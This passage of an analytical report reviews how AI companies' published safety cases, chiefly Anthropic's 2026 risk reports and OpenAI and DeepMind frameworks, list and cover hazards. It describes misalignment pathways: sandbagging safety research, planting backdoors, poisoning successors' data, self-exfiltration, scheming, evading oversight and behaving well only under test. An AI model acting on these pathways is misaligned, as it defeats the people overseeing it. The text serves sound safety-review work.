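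Prompts could help reviewers with the list, since unaided recall is the main weakness. Slovic and colleagues give examples of what experts tend to overlook. One is how one part of a system affects another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Another is how people respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged building on flood plains, so average yearly damage rose.

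Reviewers should also be careful about what they conclude when they run out of ideas. In the experiments on recall, researchers found that people with little knowledge of a subject can mistake difficulty thinking of another cause for a sign that few are left. A short list from a knowledgeable reviewer would be better than a long one that a novice struggled to produce.

The evidence for listing hazards before reading a safety case comes from experiments about cars, not from trials with safety reviewers. Kelly's steps and the assessors' guidance rest mainly on professional experience. A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could delete H7 from a safety case, ask half the reviewers to list hazards before reading it, and count how many in each group noticed the gap. If 30% would normally notice and 60% would notice after making a list, about 42 reviewers in each group would give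 an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviews are expensive because they take experts a lot of time. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) gave this as a reason to have software look for bad reasoning. Since 2024, researchers have tried language models for similar work.

In most of this research, the model is asked for defeaters, the specific reasons an argument might be wrong. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tried this on two systems. In their initial results, the models found both known defeaters and feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examines one OpenAI model in the same role. "Assurance case" is a broader term that includes safety cases. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a model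 reviews the whole argument. The researchers wrote the review criteria as formal rules and built the model's instructions from them, but they consider it crucial to keep a person involved.

Finding known defeaters and finding unforeseen ones need different tests in Gohar and Lutz's study. For known defeaters, researchers can count how many the model found from an existing list. No such list exists for unforeseen ones, so someone has to judge whether each suggestion is reasonable. "Feasible" is also a weak standard, because a power failure is a feasible objection to almost any argument about an electric alarm, even if the alarm has a good battery.

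A tool's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises as well as how many real gaps it finds. Suppose a safety case has ten real gaps. One tool reports 40 possible gaps, including eight of the real ones, and another reports 12, including six. If each false alarm takes two hours to investigate and dismiss, a reviewer would spend 64 hours on the first tool's false alarms and 12 on the second's. The extra 52 hours are worth spending if one of the two additional gaps could kill somebody, but a reviewer who has only a week would probably start ignoring the first tool's warnings.

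Language models can write safety arguments as well as review them. *SmartGSN* (2024), which presents an online tool for managing assurance cases, mentions earlier work in which GPT-4 generated safety cases. If the author and the reviewer use the same model, it may overlook the same hazard both times. Using a different model for the review would reduce this problem, although models trained on similar text may still miss the same hazards.

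Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the early results probably understate how many gaps current models would find. The results are less informative about false alarms, because a more capable model can also produce more objections that sound convincing.

The fault-tree experiment is much easier to run on a model than on people. A person who has seen the full hazard log can't review a shortened one as if for the first time, but researchers can start a new session with the model for every version. They could delete each of the ten hazards in turn, run every version many times, and record how often the model's output mentions the missing hazard. In some sessions, they could give the model only a description of the machine, to find out whether it lists more hazards without the author's argument. Some test arguments should have nothing deleted, so that the researchers can measure how often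 the model reports a gap that isn't there.

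## What published safety arguments for frontier AI models cover

AI companies' published safety arguments for frontier models cover a short list of catastrophic risks. A company usually argues that each listed risk is low or acceptable, not that the model as a whole is safe. These claims are narrower than the one in the Nimrod's safety case, which covered the whole aircraft. But each claim still covers more than the evidence behind it. For example, a company that argues the risk from misalignment is low has examined only some of the ways a misaligned model could do harm.

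### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, is the most detailed of these arguments. Its 186 pages cover the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic organises the report around three threat models, or ways a model could cause catastrophic harm. In the first, a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions. In the second, AI automates so much research and development (R&D) that power shifts abruptly or people lose control. In the third, a model helps someone make chemical or biological weapons.

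Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company considers the risks of the most serious harms still low, but higher than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, counts four threat models instead of three because it treats novel and known weapons separately. The commentary also notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated R&D "low", but less confidently, since models now score near the top of its best tests.

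Anthropic's risk report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to need one. The omission is more awkward because Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The ratings have no numbers attached, and Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". As with the classes in a risk matrix, nobody can add up the three ratings to judge the total risk.

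### How the misalignment argument fits together

Anthropic sets out the misalignment argument as eight numbered claims. In outline:

- Goal: The risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low.
  - Claims 1 to 6: Misalignment that arises by accident in training is unlikely to cause catastrophe through eight listed pathways.
  - Claim 7: The list of pathways is good enough.
  - Claim 8: The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low.

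The eight pathways form four pairs. A model could weaken safety research by quietly putting less effort into all of it or by undermining particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by leaving backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could escape control by copying itself to computers outside Anthropic or by running unnoticed on Anthropic's computers. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

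For these pathways, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

"Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
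|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with the harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The formula still helps a reviewer see which claim each row depends on most. The row for pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on Claim 3. If such misalignment existed, it would have escaped every test so far, so Mowshowitz sees little reason to expect staff to prevent the harm.

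Anthropic's explanation of its overall risk rating is also inconsistent with its Claim 8, that the risk from engineered misalignment is "low". Anthropic writes that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" overall, and that it chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. But the total risk is at least as large as its largest part, so, as Mowshowitz points out, Claim 8 already rules out an overall rating below "low".

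### "Threat modeling is sufficient"

In the ten-hazard example, the author assumes that H1 to H10 are all the hazards. Anthropic instead states the corresponding point as a claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", and argues for it. This is better practice because a reviewer can examine the reasons.

Anthropic's reasons for Claim 7 are thin, however. They take up about two pages, compared with about twelve for Claim 3. Anthropic says its staff have thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight pathways. It adds that it has a strong case that each one is unlikely or that staff would catch it in time. But this second reason covers only the pathways on the list, so it is not evidence that the list is complete.

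Anthropic's list of pathways has changed little. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot report on its Claude Opus 4 model, which took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine "representative" pathways. By February 2026 there were eight, according to a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The August list is nearly identical, with "undermining" in place of "sabotage". The list may be stable because further searching finds nothing new, or because each team started from the previous team's list. Having a second team write its own list without seeing Anthropic's would help show which explanation is right, and the overlap between the two lists would give a rough estimate of how many pathways both teams had missed.

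Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic chose its safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would do against a ninth. He would give the list much more weight if the pathways were a "held out test set" of cases that nobody had prepared for.

Even that would leave considerable doubt. Suppose somebody drew eight pathways at random from all the possible ones, and Anthropic's existing safeguards worked against every one. If 31% of all pathways lacked an adequate safeguard, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.69 to the power of eight). So eight successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that less than about a third of all pathways lacked an adequate safeguard.

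Anthropic's best answer to the objection is Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to reason or act in secret and so defeat staff oversight. A model without them would struggle to carry out any harmful plan that requires secrecy, even one nobody had listed. Just as one good control can protect a car against thousands of rare hazards, Claim 1 therefore covers some hazards that Claim 7 cannot.

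The drawback is that the argument then depends heavily on Claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Because these claims could fail together, adding up the doubts about all eight would overstate how many things have to go wrong, and multiplying their chances of failure would make a disaster look far too unlikely.

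Another gap comes from the definition of misalignment, which excludes honest mistakes and carelessness. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves out a kind of harm that has already occurred. He cites a series of failures at OpenAI that ended with the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his account, most of the damage was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. Such harm need not follow any of the eight pathways, and it does not count against Claim 7, which is about misalignment. Anthropic has in effect excluded carelessness by definition, without estimating how much risk it carries.

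### A route that the February report missed

Anthropic's own experience with safeguards against biological weapons is a better test of its lists. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build such a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors, many of which lacked adequate screening. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records of flagged conversations.

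Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covered biological weapons, but Anthropic now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since corrected the February rating from "very low" to "low".

To look for harm, Anthropic used a model to screen every message people had sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk. That seems reasonable given the search, though it relied on one model to flag conversations for review.

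The episode matters mainly because it shows that a safety report can address a risk area but miss hazards within it. A reviewer checking the February report against a list of risk areas would have correctly marked biological weapons as covered, but the report's account of how a person could reach an unfiltered model was incomplete. Anthropic writes that the discovery raises the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us", and this concern applies to the August ratings as well.

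### Unreleased and future models

A company can create risk with a model it never releases, because its staff use the model and give it access to important systems. Anthropic explains in a note how the August report covers unreleased models. The misalignment argument covers Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable released model, and an internal model called Model 2.

Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It correctly diagnosed 62.8% of the problems in a test Anthropic built from ones its own researchers once had to solve, while Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3%. But according to The Next Web, Model 2 has not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a public release. Anthropic reviewed it before internal use and first tried it in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that such reviews are much shorter and consist mostly of discussions among senior staff.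 Their evidence also comes mostly or entirely from versions saved earlier in training.

The case for Model 2 therefore relies partly on evidence from earlier models. One argument for Claim 3 is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The engineers of Ariane 5 also relied on an older system's record, which applied only while the new rocket flew like its predecessor. Anthropic does acknowledge how its argument could fail, listing among its limitations the possibility that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A reviewer can then ask how large a jump in capability would make the older evidence irrelevant.

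Risks from future models are mostly out of scope. The August report considers how today's models could corrupt their successors, but otherwise assesses only models that existed in July. This limit is legitimate as long as nobody quotes the rating as a forecast. Anthropic has had to clarify this kind of limit before. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, it reworded two sections to make clear that they concerned failures similar to those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks". Safety engineers recommend this kind of narrowing when the evidence falls short of the claim.

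*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the November system card, a report of test results, for Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model. The card presents the alignment argument "as a delta", meaning as a set of changes to an earlier argument. This avoids repetition, but any gap in the earlier list of pathways carries over unless someone revisits the list.

### Automated R&D and the wording of thresholds

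Anthropic uses a threshold for automated R&D as an early warning. A model crosses it if automation makes AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI helped. Anthropic says its research has become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to sit below the point of danger. Still, a reader cannot treat the claim that a model is below the threshold as settled, even when an outside reviewer accepts the conclusion about risk.

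METR had been more critical of the February edition, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from a model automating R&D in any domain was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the argument did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) later explained that it had written a second review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. It advised readers to use the first review, which judged the report as originally received.

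"Any domain" is a broad claim, and the evidence for it is uneven even in August. Anthropic looked beyond AI research to fields such as biotechnology, robotics, energy and weapons development. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one person Anthropic interviewed. Robotics counts as covered, but the evidence for it is weak. Mowshowitz does not expect these other fields to be the main danger, since he thinks they will lag behind AI research.

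Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old version applied to AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give significant uplift to relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. Its description of that uplift comes close to the old wording. The new threshold may be a better measure of danger, and Mowshowitz considers it a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about looking only at that path. The reviewer should ask what result the old wording would have given and what evidence justified the change, as with an open hazard that an author re-marks as "not credible".

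### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI removed it on the grounds that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reason unconvincing. He pointed out that OpenAI's earlier threshold had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest.

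A similar risk, harmful manipulation, returned a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says that this framework explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, while the older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The two documents therefore differ on whether they cover manipulation.

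OpenAI has also disclosed a risk that it could not show to be low. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Safety engineers would call this an open hazard. The size of the risk is still uncertain, but readers know which hazard is unresolved.

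Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains (CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning R&D and harmful manipulation) and describes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. Google DeepMind chose the four domains because early research suggested that severe risk was most likely to arise there. This screening decision needs revisiting as the research matures.

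The April 2026 update to the framework merged misalignment and machine learning R&D into one domain, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This reduced the number of domains, but the company dropped neither subject.

The three companies' lists overlap only in part:

| Risk area | Anthropic, August 2026 report | OpenAI, frameworks and Astra notice | Google DeepMind, framework and Gemini 3 Pro report |
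|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Argued to be low | Tracked | Assessed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Absent from the threat models | Has a risk tier | Assessed |
| Cyberattacks | No threat model of its own | Tracked; critical capability not ruled out in Astra | Assessed |
| Harmful manipulation | No threat model of its own | Has a risk tier, but no longer tracked in the older framework | Assessed |
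| Automated AI research | Argued to be low | Tracked | Assessed |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Argued to be low for present models; future models mostly deferred | Has a risk tier | Exploratory in 2025; now merged with AI research |
| Carelessness and honest mistakes by AI agents | Excluded from the misalignment threat model | No category of its own | No domain of its own |
| Job losses | Left to other publications | Absent | Absent |

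"Tracked" and "has a risk tier" mean that a framework commits the company to examining a hazard, which is weaker than a published result for a particular model. A hazard's absence from the table is not always a fault. Job losses are a different kind of harm from a released pathogen, and a company can reasonably study them elsewhere. Leaving out cyberattacks is harder to justify, since two of the three companies treat them as a potential source of severe harm.

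None of these lists amounts to a claim that a model is acceptably safe in every respect. Anthropic's ratings apply to particular threat models. OpenAI's governance framework has a step called "systemic risk acceptance determination", and Google DeepMind (2025) says that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Both phrases refer to risks that the company has identified. A journalist or customer who shortens "we judged these risks acceptable" to "the company found the model safe" turns a limited claim into a broader one, with evidence for only some of the hazards it covers.

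### Who checks the coverage

Outside reviewers have so far examined parts of these arguments, under widely varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call the review "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic could veto it or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much greater access for its November review of automated R&D. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from that review, and METR could tell readers if a redaction mattered to its findings.

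A reviewer with only the report can test its reasoning but will have trouble noticing a route the report omits. Nothing in the February report would have led an outsider to the contractor platforms. To find them, a reviewer would have needed a list of everyone who could access a model and the filters that applied to each group.

Anthropic also gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misalignment section misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The model called the section largely faithful but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment when it could have given a less specific account. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.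 The model's verdict on its own model family deserves little weight as reassurance, but its criticisms are more useful because they drew on records that outside readers could not see.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August edition. Mowshowitz recommends that it request one next time. The analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises the new governance section as thin and says that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

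Reviews that span several companies partly avoid the problem of each company choosing its own list of risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents used inside the companies. The report makes the companies easier to compare, but only on the one risk it covers, "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's control.

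### Which risks the law names

Laws can set a minimum list of risks that a company must address. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this risk narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not list manipulation or a sudden acceleration of AI research.

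The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework has tiers for the same four, and the Code is probably why manipulation reappeared there. Anthropic's August report has no separate threat model for two of them, although a company can meet its legal duties in other documents.

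Developers who sign the code must look beyond a fixed list and search for other systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. Before going ahead, they must decide whether each identified risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. Three separate ratings of "low" are not enough to judge the overall risk. That judgement can cover only the risks the developer's search has found, so a reviewer would have to examine the search as closely as the ratings.

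## Whether general-purpose AI can be judged by the same rules

Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how far the rules for reactors and aircraft apply to general-purpose AI. Engineers at York think AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without doing the work it requires. Other researchers think part of this work, listing every hazard before operation, is impossible when people discover a system's abilities only after training it.

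### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start too late. A developer typically finishes a model, tests it for dangerous capabilities, and argues from the results that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, for instance against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its development. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to give similar evidence about earlier choices, such as what went into the training data, and to keep updating the safety case until they retire the model.

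They also want developers to start by identifying hazards and recording them in a hazard log. They think developers are "in some ways" already well placed to do this, because they publish test results and system cards. But unlike a hazard log, a system card describes a model at its release and doesn't track whether each problem is still open.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an argument whose top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The argument addresses two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps somebody build a CBRN weapon. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

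For CBRN weapons, they describe how the controls might build on one another. The training data is too large for the developer to remove everything dangerous, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds training in reasoning about safety rules. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

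This is more thorough than a single round of tests before release. But Feakins and colleagues say that these are only two of many potentially hazardous events, so their example is also a partial argument. They could repair it by narrowing the top goal to the two events or adding an undeveloped goal for the others. The example is an illustration, not a case for a real model, but it suggests how easily even critics who know the rules well can make a claim much broader than its support.

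### Discovery-driven evaluation

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and concluded that listing every hazard before operation is infeasible for AI. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out later what it can do. Its behaviour also depends on the prompts, tools and data that people give it.

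They propose a "discovery-driven" pattern instead. The author makes a conditional claim, such as "AI system X is safe for interaction tasks in context C under control K", and supports it in four ways:

- Evidence that the controls work, such as limits on what the system can access.
- An explanation of each hazard found so far and of how the fix removes it. In their example, the system leaks its hidden instructions and the developer adds a filter.
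- Tests after the fix, showing that the remaining rate of the problem is below a stated threshold.
- A record of the continuing search for new hazards, linked to monitoring.

If the threshold for leaks is 1 in 1,000 conversations, about 3,000 representative test conversations without a leak would show, with 95% confidence, that the system meets it. Those tests would not measure the risk from hazards that nobody has found yet. The reviewer has to judge that risk from the controls and the record of the search, and the pattern has no rule for how many recent discoveries are too many. Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. It uses a different pattern, which compares the new system with the old one, so the discovery-driven pattern remains an untested proposal.

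The two sides are closer than they first appear, since neither would let a developer claim that a model is safe simply because it passed its tests. Engineers do not need a complete list of hazards before operation. They treat completeness as an assumption and keep the hazard log open throughout a system's life. Lee and colleagues limit the claim to a stated context, much as a strict reviewer would restrict a machine to dry weather.

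### Catastrophes only, or every kind of harm

AI researchers also narrow their safety cases by leaving out smaller harms. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The paper acknowledges that other safety cases could cover harms such as bias.

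A good argument for this focus is that some capabilities, such as expert help with a biological weapon, are dangerous in almost any setting, so a developer can study them before knowing how people will use the model. Society can also correct many smaller harms after they appear, but may not recover from the largest ones. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend lower probability limits for worse outcomes.

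Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give a more practical reason in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Companies' own frameworks already concentrate on catastrophic risks. The paper's sample limit is a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This is 1,000 times stricter than the limit in the ten-hazard example, where each accident kills one person, so the two limits allow the same expected number of deaths if the event kills exactly 1,000. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer must show that it followed its own framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, which includes defending the choice of risks.

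A cut-off based on the size of the harm can hide useful evidence. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. The same flaw might cause a small loss in one setting and a disaster in another, so a log that excludes the small loss omits a warning of the possible disaster.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a wider scope with their balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument. The top of the argument weighs safety against other ethical concerns, such as fairness and human autonomy. The arguments below it cover the whole system in its setting and the AI model inside it, which may be general-purpose or built for one task.

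One example shows why the setting matters. Researchers trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of one drug can cause serious harm. The model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians, and retraining reduced the model's rate to 8%. Testing a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities would not reveal this hazard, because it exists only when the model is used to set doses.

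Habli and colleagues include capability tests. They compare dangerous frontier capabilities to a common-cause failure, which can create problems in many applications at once. They also call for a separate argument that engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios. Their structure makes it easier to see which part of the whole a narrow safety case covers. But it is a template, and they acknowledge an urgent need for case studies.

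### No stable list of hazards

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is meant to work without a list of hazards. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The first premise is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming, even by a route nobody has listed.

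This argument surprised Barrett and colleagues when they tried to use it for their imaginary robot manufacturer. It assumes, without proof, that every route to harm needs both abilities, whereas safety arguments normally start from a list of hazards and routes to harm. Supporting the first premise therefore still requires examining the routes.

An earlier review of the same safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), looked for counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth, but both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could do the same. Knight Capital's loss is also below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define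 severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure is good evidence against the supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case was meant to cover honest mistakes, or people misusing a model that was also scheming. They recommend that reviewers work out the routes to harm themselves and compare them with the developer's.

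Barrett and colleagues divided their own argument by cause. They allowed the coding agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, split as follows:

| Cause of harm | Share of the limit | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to another safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another safety case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Developed in part |

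This division is meant to cover every harm, even unforeseen ones. But three quarters of the allowed risk depends on safety cases outside the exercise. When the researchers compared their work with guidance on human insiders, they also found routes to harm they had not considered, such as an agent that influences employees or helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

The lack of a stable list of hazards for general-purpose AI weakens the case for concentrating evidence where the risk is, because nobody can rank or add up hazards without knowing most of them. It also weakens the strict closure rule, since a developer can close every entry on a list and still have covered few of the system's hazards. The rule remains useful for the hazards that people have identified. The lack of a stable list most strengthens the case for having reviewers search for harm themselves.

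Some outside reviewers already check whether AI companies search for new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes separate grades for whether a company justifies the risks it leaves out and whether it looks for new ones through open-ended testing. One framework scored zero on both and gave no reason for omitting manipulation, AI research, and nuclear and radiological risks.

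### Capabilities that change with each model

An engineer who closes H1 on a machine can normally expect it to stay closed until somebody changes the machine or its use, but AI developers change their models often and on purpose. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case point out that a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so the company has a commercial reason to build the ability it argues the model lacks.

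Buhl and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, sketching a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Barrett and colleagues' imaginary manufacturer has a stricter rule. If the manufacturer moves from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the agent may not add code to its products until staff have rechecked the safety case. A customer can apply such a rule only if it knows about the change, and Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update a model without notice.

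These changes most weaken the view that missing evidence is doubt to be weighed, at least where it relies on past operation. A reviewer may have far less doubt about a machine after it has run safely for ten years, but ten safe months with an old AI model are much weaker evidence about a more capable one. The changes also weaken the view that evidence should follow the risk, because a hazard that was negligible last year may now be the largest.

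The strict rule can work if each closure applies to a named version, but rechecking takes a lot of work. If a team needs two weeks to recheck each of ten hazards, it will still be on the seventh when a three-month period ends. The team could recheck only the hazards that an update seems to affect, but Boeing and its regulator limited their review of the 737 MAX in a similar way and missed how an unchanged sensor could trigger new software.

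### People who seek the untested route

A person who wants to misuse a model will try another route when the first one fails, which makes misuse different from a mechanical fault such as a worn seal. Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw a lesson from cybersecurity in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They write that a defence covering 99% of the possible routes of attack may succeed only 1% of the time against a system that exploits edge cases.

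How much it helps to block most routes to misuse depends on how many attempts attackers get. Suppose a model has 100 possible routes and its safeguards block 99. A person who picks one route at random succeeds 1% of the time. If the developer bans people after ten attempts, a person who tries a different route each time has a 10% chance of succeeding. If 50 people do this separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Banning accounts is therefore much less effective against many attackers than against one. A second, independent safeguard behind the open route would help in both cases.

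This difference most weakens the view that evidence should be concentrated where the risk is. A developer might leave out a route because people rarely use it, but attackers will use it more if the common routes are blocked. A bounding analysis can still work if it assumes that somebody will find the gap and puts an upper bound on the harm they could do.

Searching for harm becomes more valuable, but the searchers have to be skilled. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, cannot try every strategy. They ask the developer to show that the team is "sufficiently competitive" with the people it imitates. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly wants a positive argument that a search that found nothing was reliable, for instance because the red team was capable and motivated. If ten experts find nothing in a week, that is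 weak evidence about what thousands of users will find in a year.

### One weakness behind several pieces of evidence

If a model can recognise a test, it may behave well only during tests. This weakness can undermine the evidence for many entries at once, though it is not itself an entry like H1, with its own route to harm.

Suppose a developer closes ten hazards with one test each, and each result has a 5% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one result is misleading, but almost no chance that all ten are. If the only possible error is that the model recognises tests, which would affect every result, there is a 95% chance that none is misleading and a 5% chance that all ten are. The developer would then have no valid evidence for any of the ten hazards, even though the log lists them all as closed.

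Barrett and colleagues list open doubts about Google DeepMind's argument and rate each as serious. A model that recognised the tests could hide its stealth and its awareness, and the evidence about both comes from the same kind of test. Their own argument relies more on checks of the agent's code. They plan to test these checks by planting harmful changes and counting how many are caught, so the result would not depend on the agent behaving honestly in a test.

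A reviewer who follows a strict rule and examines hazards one at a time can easily miss a shared weakness. A reviewer who multiplies separate confidence figures can miss it too. Tracking specific doubts works better, because the reviewer can record "the model may recognise tests" once and link it to every claim it affects. This difference therefore supports weighing doubt by tracking specific doubts, but counts against more mechanical ways of weighing it.

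### Harm that cannot be undone

Discovery-driven evaluation relies on learning from problems as they appear. That is reasonable if the first failure is a leak of hidden instructions that embarrasses the developer, but not if it is a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI.

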